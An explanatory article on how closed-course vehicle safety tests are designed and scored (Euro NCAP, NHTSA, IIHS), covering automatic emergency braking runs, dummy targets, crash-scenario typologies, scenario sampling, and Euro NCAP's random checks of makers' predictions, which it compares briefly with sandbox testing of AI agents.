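# Closed-course vehicle safety tests and their counterparts for AI agents

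## What is a closed-course vehicle test, and who runs one?

A closed-course test is a vehicle safety test on a track shut to traffic, where every other road user is a controlled target. Testers drive a car towards a soft dummy of another car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and record whether the car stops in time. They are mainly testing automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it predicts a collision. Government agencies run these tests to enforce minimum standards, and rating organisations such as the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) run them so buyers can compare cars.

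Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, now run similar tests before release. They give the agent tasks in an isolated computing environment and observe what it does. Vehicle testers have been doing this for longer and have documented their methods in great detail, so it is worth asking which of those methods would also work for agents.

### One run, from start to finish

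Testers use the word "scenario" for a described traffic situation, such as a child stepping out from behind parked cars, and they can vary its parameters. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has the car approach at 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10, by day and by night, with three possible points of impact across the car's front, for a total of 36 combinations. The child always moves at 5 km/h, which Euro NCAP describes as running, though it is closer to a brisk walk.

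The laboratory starts with a new car, the "vehicle under test". Staff run in its tyres and brakes, load it with 200 kg of driver, equipment and ballast, and set any adjustable braking-system settings to the middle. The track must be dry, almost level and free of manhole covers near the car's path. There must be no rain, wind must stay below 10 m/s, and daytime runs need bright, even light without strong shadows. Staff park two dark vehicles beside the car's path, a small family car next to the line where the child will cross and a small SUV behind it. Nothing else that could interfere with the sensors may stand nearby.

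During the run, a test driver sits in the car, but robots control the steering wheel and accelerator, and nobody touches the brake pedal. The car must stay between the set speed and 1 km/h above it, and within 5 cm of its planned line. A robotic platform moves the dummy so that the two will collide if the car doesn't brake. The run is valid only if every tolerance holds until the car's own system intervenes. If the car brakes, the robot must release the accelerator once the car has slowed by 5 km/h, because a pressed pedal could override the braking. The run ends when the car stops, the car hits the dummy, or the dummy leaves the car's path.

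At 60 km/h the car covers 16.7 m each second. Euro NCAP's minimum for the grip of the track surface allows a deceleration *a* of roughly 8.8 m/s², and a car braking that hard from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, here about 15.7 m. The car is that far from the point of impact 0.94 seconds before the collision would have happened, when the child is still 1.3 m short of it. If the car brakes any later, it can slow down but can't avoid hitting the child. Real brakes also take a moment to build up pressure, so the software has to start braking earlier than this.

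The robots make the tests repeatable. According to Autocar's *Under the skin*, AB Dynamics, which makes the robots, gives the example of a human driver who spent a day on a brake test and produced three acceptable runs out of 27. The anecdote comes from a vendor, but it is easy to believe given tolerances of 5 cm. The robots operate the car's own steering wheel and pedals, so they fit almost any car. AI Online reports that the company's software coordinates the car and the dummy to within centimetres.

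The dummy has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be soft and light enough to hit repeatedly, and it must resemble a child to every sensor the car might carry, whether camera, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The standard for pedestrian targets, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), models the child on a running six- or seven-year-old and calls for a hit at 60 km/h to cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car. One widely sold child dummy is 1.15 m tall and weighs under 4 kg, according to its maker's data sheet, 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024). To resemble a child, the dummy wears clothes and has motorised legs, since swinging limbs leave a recognisable trace in a radar signal.

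In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured an adult and a child dummy from this maker with two automotive radars over several days. They did the work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The strength of the radar reflection varied moderately from session to session, and for the child dummy it did so whichever way the dummy faced. Readings from metal calibration objects stayed steady, so the team concluded that the variation came from the dummies. The dummies stood still and no car drove at them, so the study doesn't show how often this variation would change the outcome of a braking test.

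For tests against another car, laboratories use a full-size soft dummy car. Euro NCAP approves platforms and dummies in pairs, so a supplier has to show that each combination meets the tolerances (Euro NCAP, 2025).

### What the instruments record, and what they miss

Instruments log the position and speed of the car and the dummy at least 100 times a second, with position accurate to 3 cm. The laboratory calculates the results from that log.

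The most important result is whether the car avoided the dummy. If it didn't, the laboratory records the impact speed, which Euro NCAP defines as the car's speed when the outline of its front meets an imaginary box around the dummy. With this definition, a tester doesn't have to judge by eye whether a graze was a hit. Impact speed matters because a slower collision is much easier to survive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that also rates cars, makes this argument in *New ratings address pedestrian crashes*. Euro NCAP likewise gives partial credit to a car that slows sharply but still hits the dummy.

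Some runs test the warning to the driver instead. They measure its timing by time to collision, the number of seconds left before impact if both parties keep their current speed. When the pedestrian is walking along the road ahead of the car, an audible warning counts only if it comes at least 1.7 seconds before impact. In certain tests against a stationary car, a robot presses the brake pedal 1.2 seconds after the warning, to allow for human reaction time.

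The test covers one hazard in good weather, not driving in general. Robots hold the car's speed and path fixed until the last moment, so testers cannot tell from the run whether the car or its driver would have slowed down on seeing a row of parked vehicles. A car that braked even when there was no hazard could also pass. For this reason, if a car slows by more than 35 km/h, Euro NCAP may require its maker to supply a dossier showing that false alarms are rare on real roads.

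### Crash tests and crash-avoidance tests

Most people associate car safety tests with crash tests, which measure how well a car protects people in a collision, whereas crash-avoidance tests measure how well it prevents one. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), technicians seat dummies inside the car, crash it into a barrier, and compare the loads on the dummies with injury limits. These dummies have to respond to force as a human body would, while the child dummy on the track only has to look like a child.

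Euro NCAP scores crash avoidance and crash protection separately, as two of the four parts of its 2026 rating, alongside safe driving and post-crash safety (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). The two kinds of test can also be run at different sites. Euro NCAP (2026) lists eleven accredited European laboratories, all of which run crash-avoidance tests. Three of them, AstaZero in Sweden, DEKRA in Germany and Transpolis in France, have a track but no crash-test facility.

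Crash-avoidance tests resemble tests of AI systems more than crash tests do. Engineers can predict much of how a car's structure will fold in a crash from the shape and thickness of its steel, but a braking test examines software that has to recognise a situation from sensor data and then act on it. The tester stages the situation and watches, so the result depends on the staging. If a car brakes for the dummy, the tester learns only that it brakes for things that look the same to its sensors. A pass at 40 km/h is also weaker evidence about 50 km/h than testers would like, and a software update can change the result even if the hardware stays the same. People who test AI agents have all of these problems too.

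Some terms are needed to keep the comparison straight:

- **Driver assistance** means systems that help a human who remains responsible for driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, is an example.
- An **automated driving system** (ADS) performs the whole driving task itself, within set conditions, like the system in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.
- Those set conditions are the system's **operational design domain**. For a robotaxi it might be the streets of one city, up to a certain speed, except in snow.
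- An **AI agent** acts through software tools, with whatever tools and permissions someone has given it. A coding agent asked to fix a bug will open files, edit them, run the program and submit the change.
- A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment where testers can run an agent without touching live systems, for instance a virtual machine that holds a copy of a company's code and has no internet connection.

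The sandbox stands in for the track, and its copied files and simulated services stand in for the dummies. Unlike automatic emergency braking (AEB), which has one task and a good result that everyone agrees on, the coding agent can take thousands of different actions, and some of the bad ones may look like good work.

### Who runs the tests, and what a failure costs

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the legal minimum, a set of federal safety standards that has included one for automatic braking since 2024. They need a reasonable basis for certifying a vehicle, but that can be engineering analysis or computer simulation as well as physical testing, as *Federal regulation aftermarket parts*, from the parts makers' trade association SEMA, explains. The regulator, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles in advance but checks some of them afterwards. Each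 year it buys a selection of models from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, a programme that NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* dates to 1968.

An apparent failure leads to an investigation, during which the maker can examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence holds up, NHTSA tells the maker that a recall is warranted. A maker that refuses faces a public hearing and possibly a formal finding of noncompliance. By then the cars are on the road, so the maker may have to pay to recall every one already sold. NHTSA also warns that its laboratory procedures may be less strict than the standard, so a maker that tests only to those procedures has no guarantee of complying.

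Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. If the type fails, the maker has to redesign it and delay sales. The main advantage of this system is that any failure in the test happens before customers are at risk. The drawback is that the authority has to know in advance what to test for.

Consumer ratings have no legal force. NHTSA started the first large programme, the US New Car Assessment Program, in the late 1970s to publish crash-test results for car buyers, and still runs it alongside its legal enforcement. Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997, after the British and Swedish governments decided to work together on crash testing, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. It had crashed seven small hatchbacks front-first at 40 mph into a barrier that covered only 40%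 of each car's width. The best, a Ford Fiesta, got three stars out of four. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover stopped selling it within months.

The AA's *Euro NCAP crash tests* recounts that manufacturers objected that Euro NCAP's tests were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars, and that a Volvo earned four stars five months later. The AA, a British motoring organisation, is not neutral, because it was a founding member of Euro NCAP, but the star ratings are a matter of record. Euro NCAP began testing autonomous emergency braking (AEB) in 2014 and added pedestrian dummies the following year.

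A bad rating can badly hurt a carmaker, but only if it puts off buyers, who must believe the rater is independent. According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, Euro NCAP chooses which version of a car to test and can get it anonymously from a dealer, though makers may also pay to have their own models rated. It tests only cars that already have type approval, so its stars measure safety beyond the legal minimum. By its own count, about 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating.

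IIHS gets all its money from car insurers, who pay when cars crash. Its version of the child test, described in *Front crash prevention*, also hides the child behind parked vehicles, but runs at only 12 and 25 mph (about 19 and 40 km/h) and only in daylight. The result counts toward an award that carmakers like to advertise. Under the 2026 rules in *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car needs at least an "acceptable" pedestrian rating for the basic award and a "good" one for the higher award. A car with excellent crash-test results can therefore miss both awards if its software doesn't brake for a dummy.

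## Where do the test scenarios come from?

Most vehicle test scenarios are based on police crash reports, in which officers note how the vehicles were moving, the light and weather, and how badly anyone was hurt. The US government coded a national sample of these reports into a database, the General Estimates System, and researchers used it to identify the most common and most harmful kinds of crash. Testers of AI agents have no comparable records.

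### Sorting six million crashes

*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) is a report from the Volpe Center, a research arm of the US Department of Transportation. It sorts crash records from 2004 into 37 types, including "other". The records represented about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, each involving at least one car, van, SUV or light pickup. A type describes what the vehicles were doing and the event that made the crash imminent. In "lead vehicle stopped", for instance, a driver runs into a car stopped ahead in the same lane.

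This list combines two older ones. General Motors' list described 44 crashes in short stories, including one about a man who hits a deer while driving home after dark in November on a rural two-lane road. The stories were vivid, but the crash database had no code for some of the details, such as a foot missing the brake pedal, and repeating the analysis with newer data took a lot of work. The Department of Transportation's list had 65 crash types and used the database's codes, but left out every crash with more than two vehicles.

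Najm and colleagues sorted crashes into types by elimination, in a fixed order. Early on, they removed crashes in which a driver lost control or ran a red light or stop sign, and they sorted most of the rest by how the vehicles were moving. A speeding car that skids may leave the road, hit the car in front or sideswipe one in the next lane, but these count as one type because a device that prevents the skid would prevent all three. Each crash falls into exactly one type, which helps when adding up the benefits of several safety systems. Two systems that each prevent 10% of crashes prevent about 20% together if they act on different crashes, but only 10% if they act on the same ones.

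The team then ranked the types in three ways. The first ranking is by number of crashes. The second is by total economic cost, which includes medical bills, lost work, property damage and traffic delays, but not pain or grief. The third is by "functional years lost", the years of life lost to fatal injuries plus the years of normal capacity lost to other injuries. A death counts as 42.7 years, a critical injury as 33.1 and a minor one as 0.07. The order differs a great deal between the rankings, as this selection shows (rank in brackets).

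| Crash type | Crashes in 2004 | Economic cost | Functional years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 (1) | $15.4 billion (2) | 240,000 (3) |
| Loss of control, no prior vehicle action | 529,000 (2) | $15.8 billion (1) | 478,000 (1) |
| Leaving the road, no prior manoeuvre | 334,000 (5) | $9.0 billion (3) | 270,000 (2) |
| Animal, no prior manoeuvre | 305,000 (7) | $1.6 billion (16) | 24,000 (24) |
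| Oncoming vehicle, no manoeuvre | 124,000 (15) | $6.4 billion (7) | 206,000 (4) |
| Pedestrian, no prior manoeuvre | 39,000 (27) | $4.0 billion (12) | 144,000 (6) |

"No prior manoeuvre" means that the driver wasn't turning, parking, passing or changing lanes, so the last row includes crashes in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. Crashes in that row made up less than 1% of the total, but each led to an average loss of 3.7 functional years, about 15 times the loss from running into a stopped car. Testers who chose scenarios by frequency alone would give these crashes much lower priority than collisions with deer.

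The harm figures are rougher than the counts. Police officers grade injuries on a simple scale without a medical examination, and Najm and colleagues converted those grades to a medical scale using data from 1982 to 1986. They also estimated deaths from the sample, because the separate federal register of fatal crashes lacked the codes they needed. Crashes not reported to the police aren't included.

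*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) updated the work and did use the register of fatal crashes. It lists 36 types, most of them also on the older list, and sorts the main ones into nine groups: loss of control, road departure, animals, pedestrians, cyclists, lane changes, oncoming traffic, rear-end crashes and crossing paths. These groups cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes.

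### What a test of automated driving has to specify

A tester can start designing a test of automatic emergency braking from a crash type alone, because the system only has to deal with the last few seconds before a crash. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving, so the tester also has to decide what it is trying to do, under what conditions, and whether any of its parts have failed. In *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, written for NHTSA, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) proposed a four-part framework for making these decisions. A tester can use each part as a checklist.

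The framework describes a scenario first by its manoeuvre, such as following a lane, turning or changing lanes. It then describes the operational design domain, which it divides into physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and special zones (such as school zones). The developer defines this domain, and the system should be able to detect when it is outside it.

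The third part covers the objects and events the system has to detect, such as a pedestrian or an ambulance, and how it should respond. The last part is failure behaviour. If a sensor fails, the system might carry on at lower speed, hand over to a human, pull off the road or stop in its lane. The best option depends on what has failed and where the car is.

A test case takes one or more items from each list. Thorn and colleagues give the example of a low-speed merge. The manoeuvre is a change into the adjacent lane. The domain is a straight, flat asphalt road with clear markings, a 45 mph limit and ordinary traffic, in dry weather and daylight. The system must detect and respond to vehicles ahead, alongside and behind, and the test includes no faults. The tester then specifies details such as the direction of the merge and each other vehicle's starting position and speed.

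The same lane-change case can become a failure test if someone unplugs the cable between the GPS antenna and its receiver after the car has set off but before it changes lanes. It can also become a series of tests that starts with an empty adjacent lane and gets harder until the gap between the other vehicles is too small to merge safely, at which point the system should not merge.

ISO 34502 is also an international standard for building safety evaluations around scenarios. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it offers guidance during product development and applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover a child on a city street. It also excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between the system and its user. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), a companion standard, ISO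 34505, gives a method for evaluating scenarios and a procedure for extending them into test cases.

### From one sentence to 34 billion tests

Engineers use the word "scenario" for descriptions at three levels of detail. Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021), in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, define them as follows:

- A functional scenario is a description in plain language, such as "a pedestrian crosses the path of a car that is going straight".
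- A logical scenario adds variables and a range for each one. The pedestrian might move at 0 to 20 mph, on a road with a speed limit of 5 to 55 mph.
- A concrete scenario fixes every variable at an exact value. It is the only one of the three that a laboratory can run.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. Suppose that a laboratory wants to test the crossing pedestrian with only a few values for each variable:

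| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h | 6 |
| Pedestrian speed | 5, 8 km/h | 2 |
| Impact point across the car's front | 25%, 50%, 75% | 3 |
| Light | day, night | 2 |
| Obstruction | none, parked cars | 2 |

Any value can go with any other, so there are 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 concrete scenarios. One run of each is not much evidence, because a system might brake on one occasion and not on the next. If failures are random, even a car that passes five runs out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five runs of each scenario make 720 runs. The human driver in AB Dynamics' anecdote managed 27 runs in a day, and at that pace the programme would take almost four weeks without a day off, for one car and one kind of hazard.

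If the pedestrian can also be an adult or a child, coming from the left or the right, on a road that is dry, wet or snowy, the total is multiplied by 12, to 1,728 scenarios and 8,640 runs, or 320 days of testing. Rao and colleagues list 35 properties of the road, the pedestrian and the surrounding traffic that a tester might vary in this one logical scenario. With two values for each, there would be 2³⁵ combinations, about 34 billion. Many would be impossible or pointless, but discarding 99.9% would still leave 34 million.

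So testers have to sample, and every sampling method relies on some assumption about the cases left out. The simplest method is a coarse grid, like the one above or the 36 combinations in Euro NCAP's child test. Testers who use a grid assume that a car that stops at 40 and 50 km/h would also stop at 45.

Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, used a different shortcut when they tested 13 cars in a project for the reinsurer Swiss Re. They started each scenario at its lowest speed, added 10 km/h each time the car's emergency braking reacted, and stopped once it failed to react. If the car failed by day, they marked the matching night test as a failure without running it. This saves time and equipment, but it assumes that a car never does better at a higher speed or in the dark.

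Another option is to run a very large number of cases in simulation, then test only the most informative ones on the track. Thorn and colleagues recommend this, and it seems the most sensible approach for automated driving, as long as the simulation is good enough to identify those cases.

### What makes it to the track

Before testers sample versions of a scenario, they must decide which scenarios are worth staging. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems Using Current ADAS*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues summarize the criteria behind consumer tests of driver assistance. The crash should be frequent or severe, current technology should have a chance of preventing it or making it less severe, and testers should be able to reproduce it with existing tracks and equipment.

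The last criterion excludes the two crash groups that ranked highest for functional years lost in 2004. Loss of control came first, as it did for cost, and leaving the road came second. Together, these two rows of the table above account for 27% of all functional years lost. Rao and colleagues left both groups out of their five example scenarios for automated driving because a tester can't make an ADS skid without taking over its controls, and driving off the road on command only shows that the car follows commands. They point out that a skid might still happen during another test, such as when the car brakes for a stopped vehicle on a wet bend, but warn that never skidding in such tests doesn't prove a car is safe.

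Tests must also be repeatable, which excludes more scenarios because it requires a dry track and even light. But 24% of crashes in the 2004 data happened on wet or slippery roads. A laboratory can stage darkness fairly easily, but real rain varies from minute to minute.

Dummy targets on robotic platforms work well for one child crossing a road, but they are much less useful for the rare, risky situations that engineers call edge cases, which often depend on a particular road layout, traffic pattern or kind of weather. In *Review of Simulation Frameworks and Standards Related to Driving Scenarios*, Schnelle, Salaani and colleagues (2019) argue that simulation suits edge cases better because developers can store each one and rerun it on every new version of the software.

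### Frequency or severity?

Di Lillo and colleagues criticise Euro NCAP for choosing scenarios mainly by how often they occur, which leaves out rarer but more severe crashes. They propose a relevance score that combines frequency and severity, and they used it to select scenarios from Swiss Re's accident databases for a programme of 224 possible tests.

The Swiss Re programme differed most from Euro NCAP's programme of the time in its speeds. Euro NCAP drove cars at a stationary target at 10 to 80 km/h in daylight, whereas Swiss Re used 55 to 125 km/h, by day and by night. A car at 125 km/h has about 2.4 times the kinetic energy of one at 80 km/h. The Swiss Re programme also added a pallet and a tyre lying in the road, and a child on a ride-on toy car. But it left out the low speeds, so its test of a child stepping out from behind an obstruction started at 45 km/h, while Euro NCAP's started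 at 10 km/h.

The criticism has some merit about speeds, but it is too strong as a general description. Frequency alone would be hard-pressed to explain Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests if European crashes are anything like American ones, and Schnelle and Kusano's team quote Euro NCAP's reasoning, which includes severe injuries as well as frequency. Weighting by both frequency and severity is also not new. In 2007, Najm and colleagues ranked crash types by total harm, which is the number of crashes of a type multiplied by the average harm in each. Lukianov's *An Examination of Crash Scenarios* used their data to propose ways of weighting crash types when ranking six safety technologies.

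Deciding what counts as severe is the difficult part. Di Lillo and colleagues define severity once as average material damage and elsewhere as the potential for both injury and material damage. The difference matters because a collision that kills a pedestrian may do little damage to the car, so a score based on material damage would rank pedestrian collisions lower. Outsiders can't check how much this affected the ranking, because the databases and the weights belong to Swiss Re.

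The funding is another reason for caution, because Luminar, a maker of lidar sensors, paid for the study. A prototype with lidar as its only sensor beat the production cars in most scenarios. According to the paper, Luminar had no part in the design or the analysis, but the many night tests were likely to favour lidar, which doesn't need daylight.

### What crash records can't supply

Police reports often lack the details that a test needs. In the 2004 data, the driver's attempt to avoid the crash is unknown for 65% of vehicles. For 26% of drivers, nobody recorded whether something had blocked their view, which is the situation the parked-car scenario is meant to test. Testers can use such records to see that pedestrian crashes deserve attention, but they often have to get the exact walking speed or the position of a parked car from elsewhere.

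They also contain only the occasions when things went wrong. Rao and colleagues took their fifth scenario, a highway merge, from lists of skills that an ADS ought to have. Researchers at the University of California and the robotaxi operator Waymo had drawn up these lists, which contain 47 skills in total. Other researchers start from recordings of ordinary driving, an approach that de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2022) develop in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*.

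The biggest gap in these databases is that nearly all the crashes involve human drivers. An automated vehicle may get into different kinds of crashes and may avoid the kinds that people have. When Schnelle and Kusano's team at Waymo put the company's car through Euro NCAP's child test, the car detected the dummy before the parked cars hid it and slowed down early, so the emergency that the test was meant to create never arose. Waymo has an interest in showing that existing tests don't fit its product, but its account of the result is plausible, because the scenario assumes a driver who keeps a steady speed until the child appears, as many people do.

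General Motors had anticipated part of the problem. The last entry in its list of crashes, "New", covers crashes that might not have happened without a new safety technology, for example because drivers used the technology to get around more rather than to drive more safely. An ADS could cause other new kinds of crashes. Thorn and colleagues list stopping in the lane as one response to a failure. It may be the best response available, but it leaves a stationary car in front of drivers who had no reason to expect one. Cars with human drivers break down too, but usually not because of a software update. A faulty update could impair an ADS's ability to perceive the road and stop many cars on the same day.

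Rao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether automated vehicles will crash in the same proportions as human drivers, and suggest adding new scenarios as crashes and near misses accumulate. Engineers can find some of these scenarios sooner by asking how each part of a system could fail. Thorn and colleagues did this for a generic ADS. They scored each failure from 0 to 10 for how often it would occur (*O*), how severe it would be (*S*) and how easily the system could detect it (*D*), and calculated its priority as *O* × *S* / *D*. A common, dangerous failure that the system can't detect therefore ranks highest. The scores are the team's own estimates, though, and because the method starts from faults inside the car, it is less likely to reveal what happens when every part works but people nearby misread what the car is about to do.

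## How does Euro NCAP test and score automatic braking?

Euro NCAP asks a carmaker to predict the result of every test, checks a random sample of those predictions on the track, and cuts the score if they prove wrong. This lets it score roughly 900 combinations of speed and impact point for frontal collisions, though its laboratories run only about 130 of them. Testers of AI agents can't try every case either, so it would help them to know how the checks work and whether a carmaker could gain by exaggerating its predictions.

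### Grids of speeds and impact points

Euro NCAP sets out the current rules in version 1.2 of its frontal collisions protocol, from July 2026. There are 27 scenarios, counting day and night versions separately, and together they are worth 60 points:

| Other road user | Ahead or oncoming | Test car turning | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and motorcycles | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 5 | 5 | 10 |

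The child who steps out from behind parked cars accounts for 2.5 of the 60, day and night combined.

Euro NCAP defines each scenario as a grid of test conditions. When the test car approaches a stationary car, the grid combines eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, with seven impact points, for a total of 56 cells. An impact point is a percentage of the test car's width, measured from the kerb side. At 50%, the middle of the test car's front would hit the target. At -25% or 125%, the centre of the target lies outside the test car's width, so only the corners would meet. When another car or a motorcycle crosses at a junction or comes the other way during a turn, the grid instead combines the speeds of the two vehicles.

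Euro NCAP divides each grid's cells into two groups. The Standard Range holds the basic cases that Euro NCAP expects any decent system to handle. The Extended Range holds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a small overlap between the two vehicles. The Standard Range carries 80% of the points and the Extended Range 10%. The remaining 10% is for robustness layers, which are small realistic changes to a standard test.

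Euro NCAP's test grids are much larger than they used to be. Palao, Schram and colleagues give the example of a car ahead that brakes suddenly in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. The old test used one speed, one impact point, two following distances and two rates of braking, for a total of four cases. The new grid has eleven speeds and seven impact points, which makes 77 cells, not counting any robustness layer. Palao and Schram work for Euro NCAP, and their co-authors come from test laboratories, a motoring club and the Swedish transport administration, so the paper is an insiders' account.

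A car must also meet some conditions to earn any points. Its braking system must turn on automatically at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to turn it off with one quick push of a button. At speeds up to 20 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a stationary car at every impact point in the Standard Range.

### What the maker predicts

Before testing starts, the maker gives Euro NCAP a colour for every cell. In most scenarios the colour depends on the impact speed relative to the target. These are the bands for a car that approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h:

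| Predicted colour | Impact speed (km/h) | Accepted in a check (km/h) | Value of a Standard cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | under 2 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | up to 10 | up to 12 | 0.75 |
| Orange | 10 to 20 | 8 to 22 | 0.50 |
| Brown | 20 to 30 | 18 to 32 | 0.25 |
| Red | over 30 | not checked | 0 |

Some scenarios have only green and red. For example, a car that turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle gets full marks if it avoids the collision and none if it only slows down. Head-on scenarios use the same five colours but base them on how much speed the car loses.

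The third column of the table includes a tolerance of 2 km/h in both directions, because results vary between laboratories and between a laboratory and a simulation. If the maker predicted yellow, the cell stays yellow when the car hits at 11.5 km/h. If the maker predicted orange, it stays orange at 9 km/h, although that speed on its own would be yellow. When the result falls outside the accepted range, the laboratory recalculates the colour from the measured speed, without the tolerance.

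A maker can support its colours with simulation or assert them without evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a "self-claim". To use simulation, according to Euro NCAP's virtual testing protocol, the maker first submits a dossier on its simulation model and compares simulated runs with physical ones, using scripts that Euro NCAP supplies. It then generates the colours. After Euro NCAP picks its random cells, the maker submits the simulated data for them, the laboratory runs the same cells on the track, and Euro NCAP scores how closely the two sets of curves agree. If they don't agree well enough, the maker may get a chance to simulate again.

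A maker that uses simulation for any cell in the Standard or Extended Range must use it for every cell it claims in that range. Otherwise it could simulate only the cases its model handles well and assert the rest.

### The random checks

For most scenarios, Euro NCAP draws three Standard cells and two Extended cells at random. It draws five Standard cells for the two scenarios in which a car or motorcycle crosses at a junction, which are worth the most, at 7.5 points each. It draws four for each of the two head-on scenarios, but the maker supplies simulations or its own track data for these because the runs are too dangerous to stage routinely. The draw follows the mix of colours the maker predicted, leaving out red cells because they earn no points.

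If a car does worse than predicted, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both. This helps good cars more than bad ones. If a car passes a test with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing under this rule is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*². The rule raises a 90% chance to 98%, a 20% chance to 23%, and a 50% chance to 63%, which seems generous for a system that fails half the time.

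Some cars monitor the driver with a camera and react earlier if the driver looks distracted. If the maker claims points for this, the laboratory uses a driver whom the car classes as distracted, or covers the camera, whichever gives the predicted performance. Some scores therefore describe the car at its most cautious. With an attentive driver, the car may do less than predicted in some of the harder cells, and in the Extended Range it may not intervene at all. This is reasonable, because early braking annoys drivers who have already seen the hazard.

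### What a wrong prediction costs

The checks determine how much of the predicted score the maker keeps. These are the percentages for the Standard Range:

| Checks passed | Simulated | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |

In the Standard Range, one failed check lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the maker supported its prediction with simulation, but a second failure reduces the score to zero if it didn't. For example, the Standard Range is worth 6 points in the scenario with a car crossing at a junction. If a maker predicts green throughout and the car passes three of five checks, the maker keeps 3.6 points with simulation and none without it. The Extended Range is stricter. If the car passes one of two checks, a maker that used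 simulation keeps half its score, while a maker that only made a claim gets nothing.

If a maker's simulated data doesn't match the track data well enough, Euro NCAP treats every prediction in that group of scenarios as an assertion, so a maker can't get the milder treatment by submitting a poor simulation.

The difference in treatment makes sense to methodical testers because a simulation that has matched track results in several cells provides some evidence about the untested cells, while an assertion that has failed twice gives no reason to believe the rest of it.

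### Robustness layers

Random checks discourage false predictions, but a maker can still tune its car to the grid because the protocol is public. A system could do well in all 900 cells and still fail if the pedestrian walked a little faster. Palao and colleagues give this as the main reason for adding robustness layers, and Euro NCAP found in its own trials that small changes could make some cars fail.

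The first kind, "decision and control" layers, changes how the target or the driver moves. The laboratory can test these on the track:

- **Speed.** A pedestrian moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower than in the standard test, and a crossing cyclist 5 km/h faster or 3 km/h slower.
- **Starting position.** A crossing pedestrian starts a quarter closer to the impact point. In the test with an adult coming from the kerb side, that means 3 m away instead of 4 m. At 5 km/h it takes 0.7 seconds to walk the missing metre, so the car has that much less time to notice that someone is crossing.
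- **Acceleration.** A car ahead brakes at 2 or 6 m/s² instead of 4.
- **Heading.** The target turns by 10 or 20 degrees, so the car sees it from a slightly different angle.
- **Driver input.** The robots hand the car over to the human test driver. When the target is ahead in the same lane, the driver takes the accelerator 8 seconds before the predicted collision and the steering wheel 4 seconds before it. The driver then has to drive in a relaxed way without watching the target, for instance by looking at a phone.

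The last of these is useful because it brings back the irregular steering that the robots were meant to remove. The impact point will vary from run to run, so the laboratory compares the result with the nearest cell in the grid.

The second kind, "perception" layers, changes what the car's sensors must handle. The target might be a van instead of a car, or someone on an e-scooter instead of a bicycle. A person might wear different clothes, or the test might add rain, fog, low sun, darkness or dirt on the sensors. Makers usually support these claims with data from real driving. They must show that the system still detects and classifies objects in those conditions, though it may perform somewhat worse.

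Euro NCAP can ask for a track test of some perception layers. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the layouts to the nearest few centimetres. For an adult crossing from the kerb side, the laboratory might add a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles, four bollards or a stationary second pedestrian, each 1 to 1.5 m from the walking pedestrian's path. At night, it might park a car in the next lane, facing the test car with its headlamps on. In the child test, it can swap the two parked vehicles to put the larger one next to the child, or move one so that the child walks out between them.

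For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one decision and control layer from those the carmaker has claimed. The laboratory then runs all the Standard checks with that layer in place. If the car does as well as predicted, the run counts for both the layer and the ordinary prediction, which saves a run. If the car does worse, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test without it and leaves it out of the remaining Standard checks. If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, it fails in all scenarios with that kind. For example, a car that does worse than predicted with a faster pedestrian in two scenarios loses the points for faster pedestrians in every pedestrian scenario.

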